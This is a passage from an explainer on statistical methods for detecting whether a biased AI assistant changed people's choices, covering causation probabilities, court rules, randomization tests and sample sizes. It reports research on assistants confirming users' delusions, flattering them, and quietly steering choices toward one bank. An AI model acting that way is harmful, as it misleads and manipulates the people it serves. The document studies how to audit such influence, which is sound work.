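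The savings assistant could have a chain of this more helpful kind. Suppose the slant works only by leading people to think "A is the safe one". With the slanted assistant, 5% of users have this thought, compared with 1% with the even one. The thought raises the chance of picking A from 49.5% to 99.5%. These invented figures give the same totals as before, 50% and 52%. For a user who had the thought and picked A, the chance that the slant caused the thought is between 80% and 100%, and the chance that she would have picked B without the thought is about 50%. Multiplying the two puts the probability of necessity between 40% and 51%, a much narrower range than 4% to 96%.

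But she would have to show that she had the thought, and that people who have it don't otherwise like A more than people who don't have it. The second condition is doubtful, because someone who already likes A will find it easier to believe that A is safe.

Evidence about intermediate steps can rule out the assistant's influence more easily than it can establish it. If the slant could only work through the praise, and a log shows that the user closed the window before the praise appeared, then the slant did not change her choice. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio borrow two terms from political science for this difference. A "hoop test" is a search for evidence that should exist if a claim is true, so its absence refutes the claim. A "smoking gun" test is a search for evidence that would almost prove the claim. Knowledge of the steps can support a hoop test but not a smoking gun test.

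### The doubling-of-risk rule

Courts have faced this problem for decades, mostly in cases about drugs, vaccines and radiation. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the plaintiff's illness. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that people sometimes call this the 51% rule, since any probability over 50% counts as proof.

To apply the rule, many courts have used the relative risk, which is the rate of the illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 10 in 1,000 unexposed people fall ill and 20 in 1,000 exposed people do, the relative risk is 2. Ten of the 20 exposed patients would seem to have fallen ill anyway, and the product seems to have caused the other ten illnesses. When the relative risk is above 2, the extra cases outnumber the usual ones, so a court may conclude that the product more likely than not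 caused a given patient's illness.

A federal court in California used this reasoning in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that a relative risk above two meant a greater than 50% chance that the vaccine was responsible, according to *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law. The blog also quotes a passage giving the same threshold from the 1994 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which American judges consult.

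If the exposed and unexposed groups were comparable to begin with, a relative risk (RR) above 2 implies a probability of necessity above 50%, because the lower limit on that probability, (p1 − p0) / p1, equals 1 − 1/RR. Tian and Pearl therefore call the rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not". An RR of 2 or less does not by itself show that the probability is 50% or lower.

A court should not use the rule in reverse, because a relative risk below 2 means only that the lower limit is below 50%, and the probability itself may be much higher. The savings assistant's slant has a relative risk of only 1.04, yet the probability that it changed the claimant's choice could be as high as 96%. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes a closely related mistake as one of the most common that experts make. They present the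 share of the exposed group's cases that are extra to the court, without qualification, as the probability that the exposure caused this person's illness. Greenland wrote that the mistake had become so widespread that it appeared in precedents and legislation.

Greenland and the epidemiologist James Robins also pointed out that an exposure can harm people by making an outcome happen sooner. *Causality and Association* explains how this biases the relative risk in the defendant's favour, because some exposed people would have fallen ill later anyway and the comparison doesn't count them as extra cases. Something similar could happen with the savings accounts. Suppose every user would have opened account A by December, and the slant persuades them all to do it in January. A researcher who counts accounts at the end of the year will find a relative risk of exactly 1, although the slant affected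 everyone.

On the defence side, Schachtman Law replies that such objections are "potentially true, but the burden remains on the proponent", meaning the person who brings the claim. It adds that someone who thinks the average hides a more vulnerable group should study that group, and can then calculate a relative risk for it. This is a fair point about who should win the case, because a claimant who can show only that the probability is between 4% and 96% hasn't shown that it is above 50%. But a court that rejects her claim on these grounds has found only that she didn't prove it, and an expert who tells the court that the assistant probably made no difference is going beyond the data.

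American courts haven't all followed the rule. In 1999 an appeals court rejected a trial court's analysis along these lines in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The second edition of the judges' manual also treated the subject with more nuance than the first. *Causality and Association* mentions that some people have argued for a stricter rule, in which the lower end of the estimate's margin of error should also be above 2, because a study only estimates the relative risk.

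A rule based on doubling would strongly favor anyone who biases common choices. When half of all users would pick A without the slant, doubling that share would mean that every user picks A. That would be forcing the choice, so merely biasing it could not meet the threshold. If the slant raises A's share to 52% and drives nobody away, it changes 20 choices in every 1,000 users, but none of the 520 people who picked A could win a case. With the account that goes from 1% to 3%, the slant also changes 20 choices in 1,000, but all 30 people who picked the account could win, including the ten who would have picked it anyway.

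*The Probability of Causation* ends with sympathy for the judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Instructions and logs

The methods above use only people's choices to estimate the influence of the developer's software. A sceptic could object that fraud investigators read emails rather than relying on outcomes alone. An auditor could similarly read the developer's instructions to the assistant, the logs that record which version each user had, and the transcript of what the assistant wrote.

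The sceptic is right that attempts to bias people's choices can be detected without aggregate data. If the auditor finds a line that tells the assistant to name account A first and praise it, he has proved that the developer tried to influence people, without comparing one person with another. In a real case, xAI traced some strange answers from its chatbot Grok to a change in its instructions.

A single transcript can sometimes be enough as well. If the assistant told the user that account B charges a fee when it doesn't, anyone can check that the statement is false, whether or not it changed her mind. A law against lying to customers, or against secretly taking money to favor one bank, could be enforced with this kind of evidence alone.

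Subtler biases leave less evidence. Training can make a model prefer A without anyone writing that preference down, so there may be no written instruction to find. A transcript in which the assistant speaks a little warmly of A is also weak evidence, since an unbiased assistant will sometimes do the same. But an auditor can copy the software, which he can't do with a person, ask it the same question a thousand times with and without a suspicious instruction, and compare the answers. This is still a comparison of groups, but of answers rather than people, and he can collect as many answers as he is willing to pay for.

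None of these records shows whether the slant changed what the user did. The 4% and 96% limits already assume that she had the slanted assistant, so a log proving that she did doesn't narrow them.

If she says that she picked A because the assistant called it safe, her testimony adds evidence about one of the intermediate steps. But people often don't notice when an assistant has influenced them, and a person who has lost money has a reason to blame someone else.

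### What 1.5 million Claude conversations can show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to find harmful influence in conversation records. The researchers came from the University of Toronto, the ACS Research Group and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that let them study patterns without reading people's chats.

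The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Since transcripts seldom show a person's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these three forms. A smaller Claude model first filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each form as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, an assistant that failed to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild for distorting reality, and one that confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe.

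Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential disempowerment had actually occurred, which they call actualized disempowerment. For beliefs, a sign might be that the user acted on a false idea the assistant had endorsed. For actions, the sign was often regret, as when some users sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The classifier found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations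 and of actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. It found no case for value judgments.

The ratings are rough. On a test set, more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Small error rates also matter when something is this rare. If a classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The paper warns against treating its figures as precise.

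Even a perfect classifier could not determine whether Claude influenced a user, because a transcript contains what Claude wrote and what the user said next, but not what she would have said, believed or done if Claude had answered differently.

In the cases about beliefs, the assistant seldom invented the false idea. More often the user arrived with a suspicion, asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. If such a user then cuts off her family, Claude's agreement may have led her to do it, or she may have been going to do it anyway. The transcript would be the same in both cases. The regretful messages are better evidence, because the user says she acted against her own judgment, though people also regret messages they wrote without help.

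According to the paper, its estimates of actualized disempowerment are probably too low, because people may never notice what happened or never come back to report it. That is reasonable for a count of people who adopted false beliefs or acted against their values. But as a count of people whose behaviour Claude changed, the estimates could be too high or too low, because they leave out people who were influenced and stayed silent, and include people who would have done the same thing anyway.

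Complaints would be a poor way to find the missing cases. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently taken on false beliefs. Ratings were lower only where users had acted on Claude's advice or judgments, and often regretted it. Sharma and colleagues add that here too they can't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer.

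Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. But the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed over the same period, or they may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, and the paper doesn't attribute the rise to any single cause. Its recommended next steps include interviews with users, studies that follow people across several conversations, and randomized trials.

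A single transcript can come close to proving one kind of effect, an outcome that would almost never happen without the influence. For such outcomes, the lower limit on the probability of necessity approaches 100%. Some users in the study asked Claude for romantic messages and appear to have sent them word for word. Hardly anyone would have written exactly those sentences alone, so the transcript is excellent evidence that Claude determined the wording. The decision to send a message at all is much more likely to happen without Claude. Someone who asks for help with a break-up message has usually thought about breaking up already, and the transcript can't show whether they would have gone through with it without Claude's help.

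## What does a comparison of groups reveal, and what does it miss?

Suppose an auditor knows that 50% of users pick account A with the even assistant and 52% with the slanted one. When one user picks A, the auditor multiplies by only 1.04 the odds that the user's assistant is slanted. When a user doesn't pick A, he multiplies them by 0.96. If many users have the same assistant, he can do this for each of them. If 52 out of 100 users pick A, he multiplies by 1.04 fifty-two times and by 0.96 forty-eight times, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.08. If 5,200 out of 10,000 users pick A, the ratio is about 3,000.

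In practice he seldom knows either percentage beforehand, so he has to estimate both by comparing two groups.

### Why pooling works

If users choose independently and about half of them pick A, the number of A picks among *n* users typically differs from its expected value by about 0.5 × √*n*. That is 5 picks among 100 users (5 percentage points) and 50 picks among 10,000 (half a point). With a hundred times as many users, the random variation in the share is ten times smaller, but the 2-point shift stays the same.

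The difference between two groups varies more than either group's share, because chance affects both. Its typical size, called the standard error, is

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*n*) )

where *n* is the number of users in each group and *p* is the share who pick A in both groups together, here 51%. The test statistic is the observed difference divided by the standard error.

| Users per group | Difference | Standard error | Test statistic |
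|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | 7.1 points | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 2.2 points | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.71 points | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 0.22 points | 8.9 |

If the slant has no effect, the statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only 5% of experiments. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can raise an alarm whenever the statistic falls outside that range. A value of 0.28 is well inside it, but chance alone would produce a value at least as far from zero as 2.8 in only about one experiment in 200. The table assumes that the observed shares are exactly 50% and 52%. Real shares would vary, so the auditor needs a separate calculation to find a sample size that makes an alarm likely.

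Pooling doesn't correct the error that arises when users pick their own assistant. That error is as large with ten million users as with a hundred, but the test statistic grows with the sample, so the mistaken result looks more certain.

### Shuffling the labels

The standard error formula assumes that users choose independently. The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed a test that relies only on the random assignment of users to groups. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, describes this randomization test, which would work like this for the savings assistant:

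1. Calculate the difference between the groups, which is 2 points.
2. Suppose that the slant changed nobody's choice. Every user would then have picked the same account with either assistant.
3. Leave the users' choices as they are, but shuffle the labels "slanted" and "even" among them at random, and calculate the difference again.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
5. Count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. This share is the p-value.

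With 10,000 users per group, about one shuffle in 200 produces a difference of 2 points or more, so either the slant changed someone's choice or the random assignment produced a rare fluke. Ding mentions that the statistician Donald Rubin viewed the test as a "stochastic proof by contradiction". With 100 users per group, nearly nine shuffles in ten produce such a difference, so a 2-point difference is no evidence of a slant.

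The chance that the slant had no effect depends partly on how plausible an effect was to begin with, just as the auditor's conclusion about a single user depended on his starting odds. A p-value of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that this chance is 0.5%.

### Zero on average, or no effect on anyone

The hypothesis in Step 2 is that the slant affected nobody, which is a stronger claim than an average effect of zero. If nobody was affected, the average effect must be zero, but it can also be zero when many people were affected, as it was for the heart transplants in Zeus's family. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) calls the stronger claim a "sharp" hypothesis, because together with the data it determines every user's missing potential outcome. The claim about the average is a "weak" hypothesis.

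A developer makes the sharp claim by saying that the assistant doesn't sway anyone, and the weak claim by saying only that it doesn't bring the bank extra customers. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who objects that the sharp claim is "an uninteresting hypothesis of exactly zero effects". He has a point, since almost any change of wording will affect somebody among ten million users. The auditor would usually learn more from estimating the average effect and its margin of error than from testing whether the assistant affected anyone.

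Tests of these two claims can also seem to contradict each other. If the average effect isn't zero, the slant must have affected someone, so an auditor who rejects the weak claim should also reject the sharp one. But Ding simulated 1,000 experiments on 100 people and found 15 in which the usual tests rejected the weak claim but not the sharp one. This can happen because the tests estimate random variation differently. The randomization test of the sharp claim pools both groups, so a real difference between them makes the outcomes look more variable and the evidence weaker.

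For the savings assistant, the two methods give test statistics of 2.829 and 2.830, so the choice between them hardly matters. It can matter for graded outcomes, such as the amount a user deposits, when the groups differ in size. A randomization test may then raise too many false alarms about the average. To correct this, each difference can be divided by its standard error before the shuffles are compared. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the test then remains exact for the sharp claim and is also accurate for the weak claim in large samples.

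### When opposite effects cancel

Suppose every user has a 50% chance of picking A with the even assistant. The slant raises this to 60% for users under 40 and lowers it to 40% for older users, who distrust the praise. Half the users are under 40.

| Users | Pick A with the even assistant | Pick A with the slanted assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 40 and over | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
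| All users | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Among a million users, the slant adds about 50,000 picks of A from younger users and removes about 50,000 from older ones. An auditor who counts only how many people pick A will find no effect, however many users he adds. For a whole group, a list of yes-or-no choices shows only the share who said yes, and that share is the same with both assistants. A more sophisticated test can't help, because Ding proves that with yes-or-no outcomes every test statistic is equivalent to the difference in averages.

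If the auditor knows the users' ages, the effect is obvious. With 10,000 users per group, half of them under 40, the test statistic is about 10 for the younger users and −10 for the older ones. If he divides them by income instead, and income is unrelated to age, he will again find zero in every income group. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that averaging by measured characteristics reveals only the differences in effects that those characteristics can explain.

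Real interventions could plausibly have opposite effects on different people. *Identification and Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects under Non-compliance or Non-ignorable assignment* (2018) mentions payments for exercise, which can get inactive people moving but may reduce the motivation of people who already exercise.

AI advice can move people in opposite directions too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The sycophantic AI flattered people and mostly offered reasons that supported their initial leanings. On average, the advice moved people away from those leanings, contrary to what most of the surveyed experts had predicted. If equal numbers of people had leaned each way on a decision, and the advice had moved both sides equally, the total for each option would not have changed.

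An auditor who doesn't know which characteristic matters may test many. If he tests 20 separate subgroups in which there is no effect, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, he has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. He can reduce that chance to about 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.25% in each subgroup, but this makes small effects harder to detect. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) develops a less strict approach, which limits the share of false alarms among the subgroups that the auditor flags.

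An investigator shouldn't wait for an overall effect before looking at subgroups, because opposite effects in different subgroups can cancel out. *Detecting Heterogeneous Treatment Effect with Instrumental Variables* (2019) tested a method that divides people into subgroups only after an overall test has found an effect. The method did poorly in simulations with equal and opposite effects, and the paper cautions against using it when investigators expect such effects.

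AI assistants can write a new reply each time, which creates a different problem. Suppose the auditor generates two replies for every user and shows her one at random. If he labels the replies "first" and "second" in no particular order, the average difference between their effects is zero by construction. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) makes this point about AI-written sales pitches. To learn anything from the average, he has to label the replies by some feature, such as which one praises A more.

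### Comparing whole distributions

Graded outcomes can reveal opposite effects even if the auditor knows nothing about the users. Suppose he asks them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they are to pick A, and their ratings are accurate. The slanted assistant raises the ratings of half the users by 10 points and lowers those of the other half by 10 points.

| Rating | Even assistant | Slanted assistant |
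|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 40 | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 25% | 25% |
| 70 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Average rating | 50 | 50 |

The average rating is the same, but the ratings are more spread out. Several tests compare whole distributions like these, and they differ in what they can detect:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the share of users at or below each rating and finds the largest gap between the groups. Here the gap is 12.5 points. With 10,000 users per group, chance alone would produce a gap above about 1.9 points no more than one time in 20.
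- The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test compares each user of the slanted assistant with each user of the even one and counts who gave the higher rating. It would probably miss this effect, because each side would win equally often.
- Kernel tests score how similar each pair of answers is, then check whether answers from the same group are more alike than answers from different groups. Martinez-Taboada, Ramdas and Kennedy (2023), in *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test for the Kernel Treatment Effect*, developed one to find effects that an average would miss, such as a change in the spread.

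The auditor could also measure how far each answer is from the middle of the scale. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found the reverse for decisions. Either effect might not show up in an average, because people on opposite sides move in opposite directions.

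The two distributions also put a minimum on how many people moved. Nobody gives a rating of 30 with the even assistant, so the 12.5% who give it with the slanted one must have moved down. By the same reasoning, at least 12.5% must have moved up. Kaji and Cao (2023) derive limits of this kind in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* and apply them to a welfare reform. They find that a substantial share of workers increased their hours and a substantial share reduced them.

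These limits can be far from the truth, as in the example, where half of the users moved each way. A comparison of distributions can even miss an effect completely. If the slant moved every user at 40 to 60 and every user at 60 to 40, the two columns would be identical.

### One person's choices as a group

An auditor can also pool one person's choices over a long series, with the slant switched on at random, as Pearl's headache example suggested.

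If the slant raises her own probability from 50% to 80%, the auditor needs about 36 independent choices with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% false-alarm rate. At one choice a day, that takes about ten weeks. A shift from 50% to 52% needs about 9,800 choices with each assistant, or about 54 years. So a series of one person's choices can show that she is easily swayed, but the auditor needs many people to detect a small shift.

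People also change over time. Suppose her chance of picking similar accounts rises steadily from 50% to 54% over the series because her friends recommend them. If she has the even assistant for the first half and the slanted one for the second, her averages will be about 51% and 53%, and the slant will seem to have had a 2-point effect when it had none. Switching at random prevents this error because each assistant is equally likely at every point in the series.

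Even with random switching, one choice can affect the next. If the assistant persuades her on Monday that A is safe, she may still believe it on Tuesday, when she has the even assistant. That makes her choices with the two assistants more alike and shrinks the measured effect. A slant that changed her mind permanently on the first day might seem to have no effect. *Person as Population* (2019) gives an invented example in which a treatment adds 5 points to a person's outcome if she hasn't had it recently, but only 1 point if she had it in both of the last two periods.

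Medical researchers deal with carry-over by leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout period. The length of the gap depends on how long the treatment's effect lasts. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) assumed that alcohol's effects carried over for no more than a day, because the body usually eliminates alcohol within 12 hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for how long an effect on someone's opinion of a bank lasts.

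An auditor who combines series from several people must not treat every choice as independent. If someone always picks the same account, 100 of their choices provide hardly more information than one. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) therefore treats each person, rather than each choice, as an independent unit when analysing surveys that ask people to choose repeatedly between options.

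### Checking the results as they arrive

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor of a live system receives new choices every minute and will want to keep testing and stop at the first significant result. Even if the slant has no effect, the test statistic fluctuates as users arrive, and each additional test raises the chance of finding it beyond 1.96 at least once.

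*Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, cites calculations from 1969 by Armitage and colleagues for evenly spaced looks:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

Molitor and colleagues got a similar result by simulating people who chose at random between two options. When they ran an ordinary test after every ten people, from the 100th to the 2,500th, about 35% of the simulations produced a false alarm. An auditor who never stops testing is certain to get one eventually.

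An investigator who knows how many times he will look at the data can use a stricter threshold each time. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case in which ten looks raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. Requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look brings the rate back to 5%.

Anytime-valid tests let the auditor check the results as often as he likes and stop whenever he likes. Such a test can be understood as a bet against the claim that the assistant favors neither option. Suppose the auditor knows that users pick A exactly 50% of the time at baseline. He starts with $1 and multiplies his money by 1.04 whenever a user picks A and by 0.96 whenever a user picks B. If the assistant favors neither option, his expected gains and losses balance, so his expected total stays at $1 however long he bets.

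In a fair game like this, his chance of reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If it were higher, he could plan to stop at $20, and his expected fortune would be more than $1. He can therefore check his money after every user and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the assistant is slanted, he will reach $20 after about 3,700 users on average. His fortune is the same likelihood ratio that barely changed after one choice.

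Someone looking for a bias usually knows neither the baseline nor the size of the shift. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) handles this by comparing two groups and averaging over many possible effect sizes. On data from more than 40,000 online experiments, its test sometimes needed two or three times as many users as an ordinary test whose planner had guessed the effect size correctly. When the planner's guess was off by 30% or 50%, the new test usually finished sooner. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh had all worked for or advised Optimizely, which sells software for such experiments, but the need for more users that they report counts against their own method.

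In the simulation by Molitor and colleagues, the anytime-valid test kept the false alarm rate below 5%. They also calculate a range of plausible effects that stays valid however often someone checks it. An auditor could therefore stop once the range was narrow enough, even if it included zero. If it ran from −0.5 to 0.5 points, the auditor could report that any average effect was probably smaller than half a point, though opposite effects might still be cancelling each other out.

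A test can fail to raise an alarm even when there is something to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used an anytime-valid test to check whether a service was secretly substituting a different AI model for the one it advertised. The test stopped early when the models behaved very differently. When they behaved almost identically, it raised an alarm within 200 queries in fewer than 1% of 2,000 runs, and the paper treats such an audit as indeterminate.

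## How many people does a test need?

An auditor who tests too few people will probably miss a real slant. Before recruiting anyone, he can calculate how many people he needs from the smallest effect he wants to find, the false-alarm rate he will accept and the power he wants. Researchers usually choose a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, which means they miss a real effect of the chosen size one time in five.

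### Working out the number

With *n* users per group, and each group's own share in place of the combined one, the previous section's standard error becomes

standard error = √( [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / *n* )

Each term in the square brackets is the variance of a yes-or-no choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. The variance is 0.25 when half of users pick A, and close to zero when almost everyone or almost nobody does.

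As before, the auditor raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect is exactly that large, chance will make the observed difference too small about half the time, so the test has only 50% power. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so 80% power requires a true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Gelman and Carlin (2014) give the same figure in *Beyond Power Calculations*.

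Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. For the savings assistant, the square brackets contain 0.25 + 0.2496 = 0.4996. Multiplying by 7.85 gives 3.92, and dividing by 0.02² gives about 9,800 users in each group.

| Baseline (p0) | Shifted (p1) | Effect | Users needed per group |
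|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 50% | 52% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 0.1 point | 3.9 million |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 point | 163,000 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect half as large needs four times as many users.

Detecting a shift of 0.1 percentage points takes 24 times fewer users when the baseline is 1% than when it is 50%, because a rare choice varies less. But a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% is a 10% increase in how many people pick the option. At a baseline of 50%, a 10% increase would be 5 points, which the auditor could detect with 1,560 users per group. So if he cares about proportional changes, he needs more users to test a rare choice than a common one.

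### What raises the number

The table assumes that everyone in the first group meets the slant, that users choose independently and that the auditor tests only one outcome.

Suppose only half of the users with the slanted assistant read far enough to see the praise for A. If the praise shifts those users by 2 points, the average effect across the whole group is 1 point, and the auditor needs 39,000 users per group instead of 9,800. If only one user in ten reads the praise, he needs about 100 times as many users as he would if everyone read it. J-PAL's *Six Rules of Thumb for Determining Sample Size and Statistical Power*, a guide from a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, includes the rule that a programme few people take up needs a larger sample.

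If friends discuss their savings, the auditor may have to give everyone in a community the same assistant, so that users of the two versions don't influence one another. But people in a community tend to choose alike, so 50 neighbours provide less information than 50 strangers. J-PAL measures this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all choose the same way. With *m* users in each community, the auditor has to multiply his sample by

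1 + (*m* − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With 50 users per community and a correlation of only 0.02 between users in the same community, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.98, so the test needs about 19,400 users per group, in 388 communities. Recruiting more people in the same communities soon stops helping, because at this correlation the test needs at least 196 communities per group, however many people live in each.

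The required sample grows slowly with the number of outcomes tested. Suppose the auditor checks 20 kinds of choice for bias and, as with 20 subgroups, requires a p-value below 0.25% for each. The difference must then exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the sample for a 2-point shift to about 18,700 per group. With 1,000 kinds of choice and a threshold tightened to match, the auditor would need about 30,000 per group, roughly three times as many as for one kind.

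An influence aimed at a few people is much harder to find. Suppose the assistant praises A only to the 5% of users it has identified as easiest to persuade, and shifts their choices by 2 points. The average effect across all users is then 0.1 point, 20 times smaller than before, so the auditor needs 400 times as many users, or 3.9 million per group.

If the auditor knew who the targets were, he could test only them. He would still need 9,800 in each group, and since only one user in 20 is a target, he would have to search through 196,000 people to fill each group. That is a twentieth of the number he would need without knowing the targets. But the developer may have picked them with a model trained on years of private data, in which case the auditor can't repeat the selection without access to that model or its records.

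### The developer's millions and the auditor's thousands

Suppose the developer gives the slanted assistant to 100 million users. A's share rises by 2 percentage points, a net gain of 2 million picks. An outside auditor can afford to test 1,000 people in each group. The true effect is then 0.89 standard errors, so the auditor will detect it only about 15% of the time.

The bank's gain grows in proportion to the number of users, whether or not anyone can measure it. The auditor's standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people he tests. J-PAL defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true effect that a test would find with the chosen power. For choices with a 50% baseline and a power of 80%, it is:

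| Users per group | Minimum detectable effect | Net picks added by this effect among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 6.2 million |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 2.0 million |
| 100,000 | 0.63 points | 630,000 |
| 1 million | 0.20 points | 200,000 |
| 50 million | 0.028 points | 28,000 |

A large platform can fill groups of a million, as Netflix has done, but few outsiders can. In the last row, all 100 million users are in the experiment. If each of them makes only one choice, no experiment on this population could reliably detect a shift smaller than 0.028 points. Some biasing is therefore too weak to detect even in aggregate, although it could still bring the bank thousands of customers.

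### Why small tests exaggerate

Even when the auditor's small test gives a significant result, it will greatly overestimate the size of the effect. With 1,000 users per group, a difference must be at least 4.4 points to be significant. The true effect is 2 points, so any significant estimate will be more than twice as large.

| Users per group | Power to find a 2-point shift | Smallest significant difference | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates in the wrong direction |
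|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 13.9 points | 8.3 times the truth | 21% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 4.4 points | 2.8 times the truth | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 1.4 points | 1.1 times the truth | almost none |

Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate the "exaggeration ratio." They find that it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and that estimates in the wrong direction become common below about 10%.

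Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a survey of 2,972 Americans, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference of 8 points. But other research had found that factors such as the parents' age and race change the share of girls by no more than about 2 points. If looks made a difference of 1 point, which they think is much too generous, a significant result from a survey of this size would be about eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

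Something similar seems to have happened with a test of website buttons that covered 919 visits. Rounding the buttons' corners apparently raised the share of people who clicked by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the test at a much larger scale and found little or no effect. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports on eight large tests of rounded buttons and three other design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users. Even these tests were too small to measure effects on revenue per user or the share of users who bought something.

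An auditor who uses the result of a small test to plan a larger one can therefore recruit too few people. Suppose the true effect is 2 points, but his test with 1,000 users per group finds a significant effect of 5.5 points, which is about the average for significant results from a test of that size. He calculates from the formula that he needs only 1,290 users per group to confirm it. With that many users, the second test has a power of about 17% to detect the true effect. It will probably find no significant effect, and he may wrongly conclude that the developer has removed the slant.

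Gelman and Carlin recommend taking a plausible effect size from outside research instead, and using it to calculate how often a test would exaggerate the effect or get its direction wrong. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, objects that the calculation about direction is incoherent. He prefers to teach people about the smallest difference that a test could have found significant, which for the auditor is 4.4 points. In a reply, Gelman defends the calculations for studies that select results by statistical significance, though he seldom uses them himself because he seldom selects results that way. Both accept that significant results from small tests tend to be inflated. The auditor can avoid much of this problem by publishing every estimate, significant or not, with its margin of error.

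### What 25 advertising experiments could measure

Advertisers pay to shift people's choices, so they have good reason to measure the shift, and some can test millions of people. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total. In the typical experiment, the range of plausible returns on the ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide.

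Their working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with a typical retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads have to raise average spending by 35 cents over two weeks, from a baseline of about $7. But most people buy nothing in those two weeks and a few spend a lot, so individual spending has a standard deviation of $75.

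For amounts of money, the two variances in the formula are the squares of the standard deviations. The retailer needs

*n* = 7.85 × 2 × 75² / 0.35²

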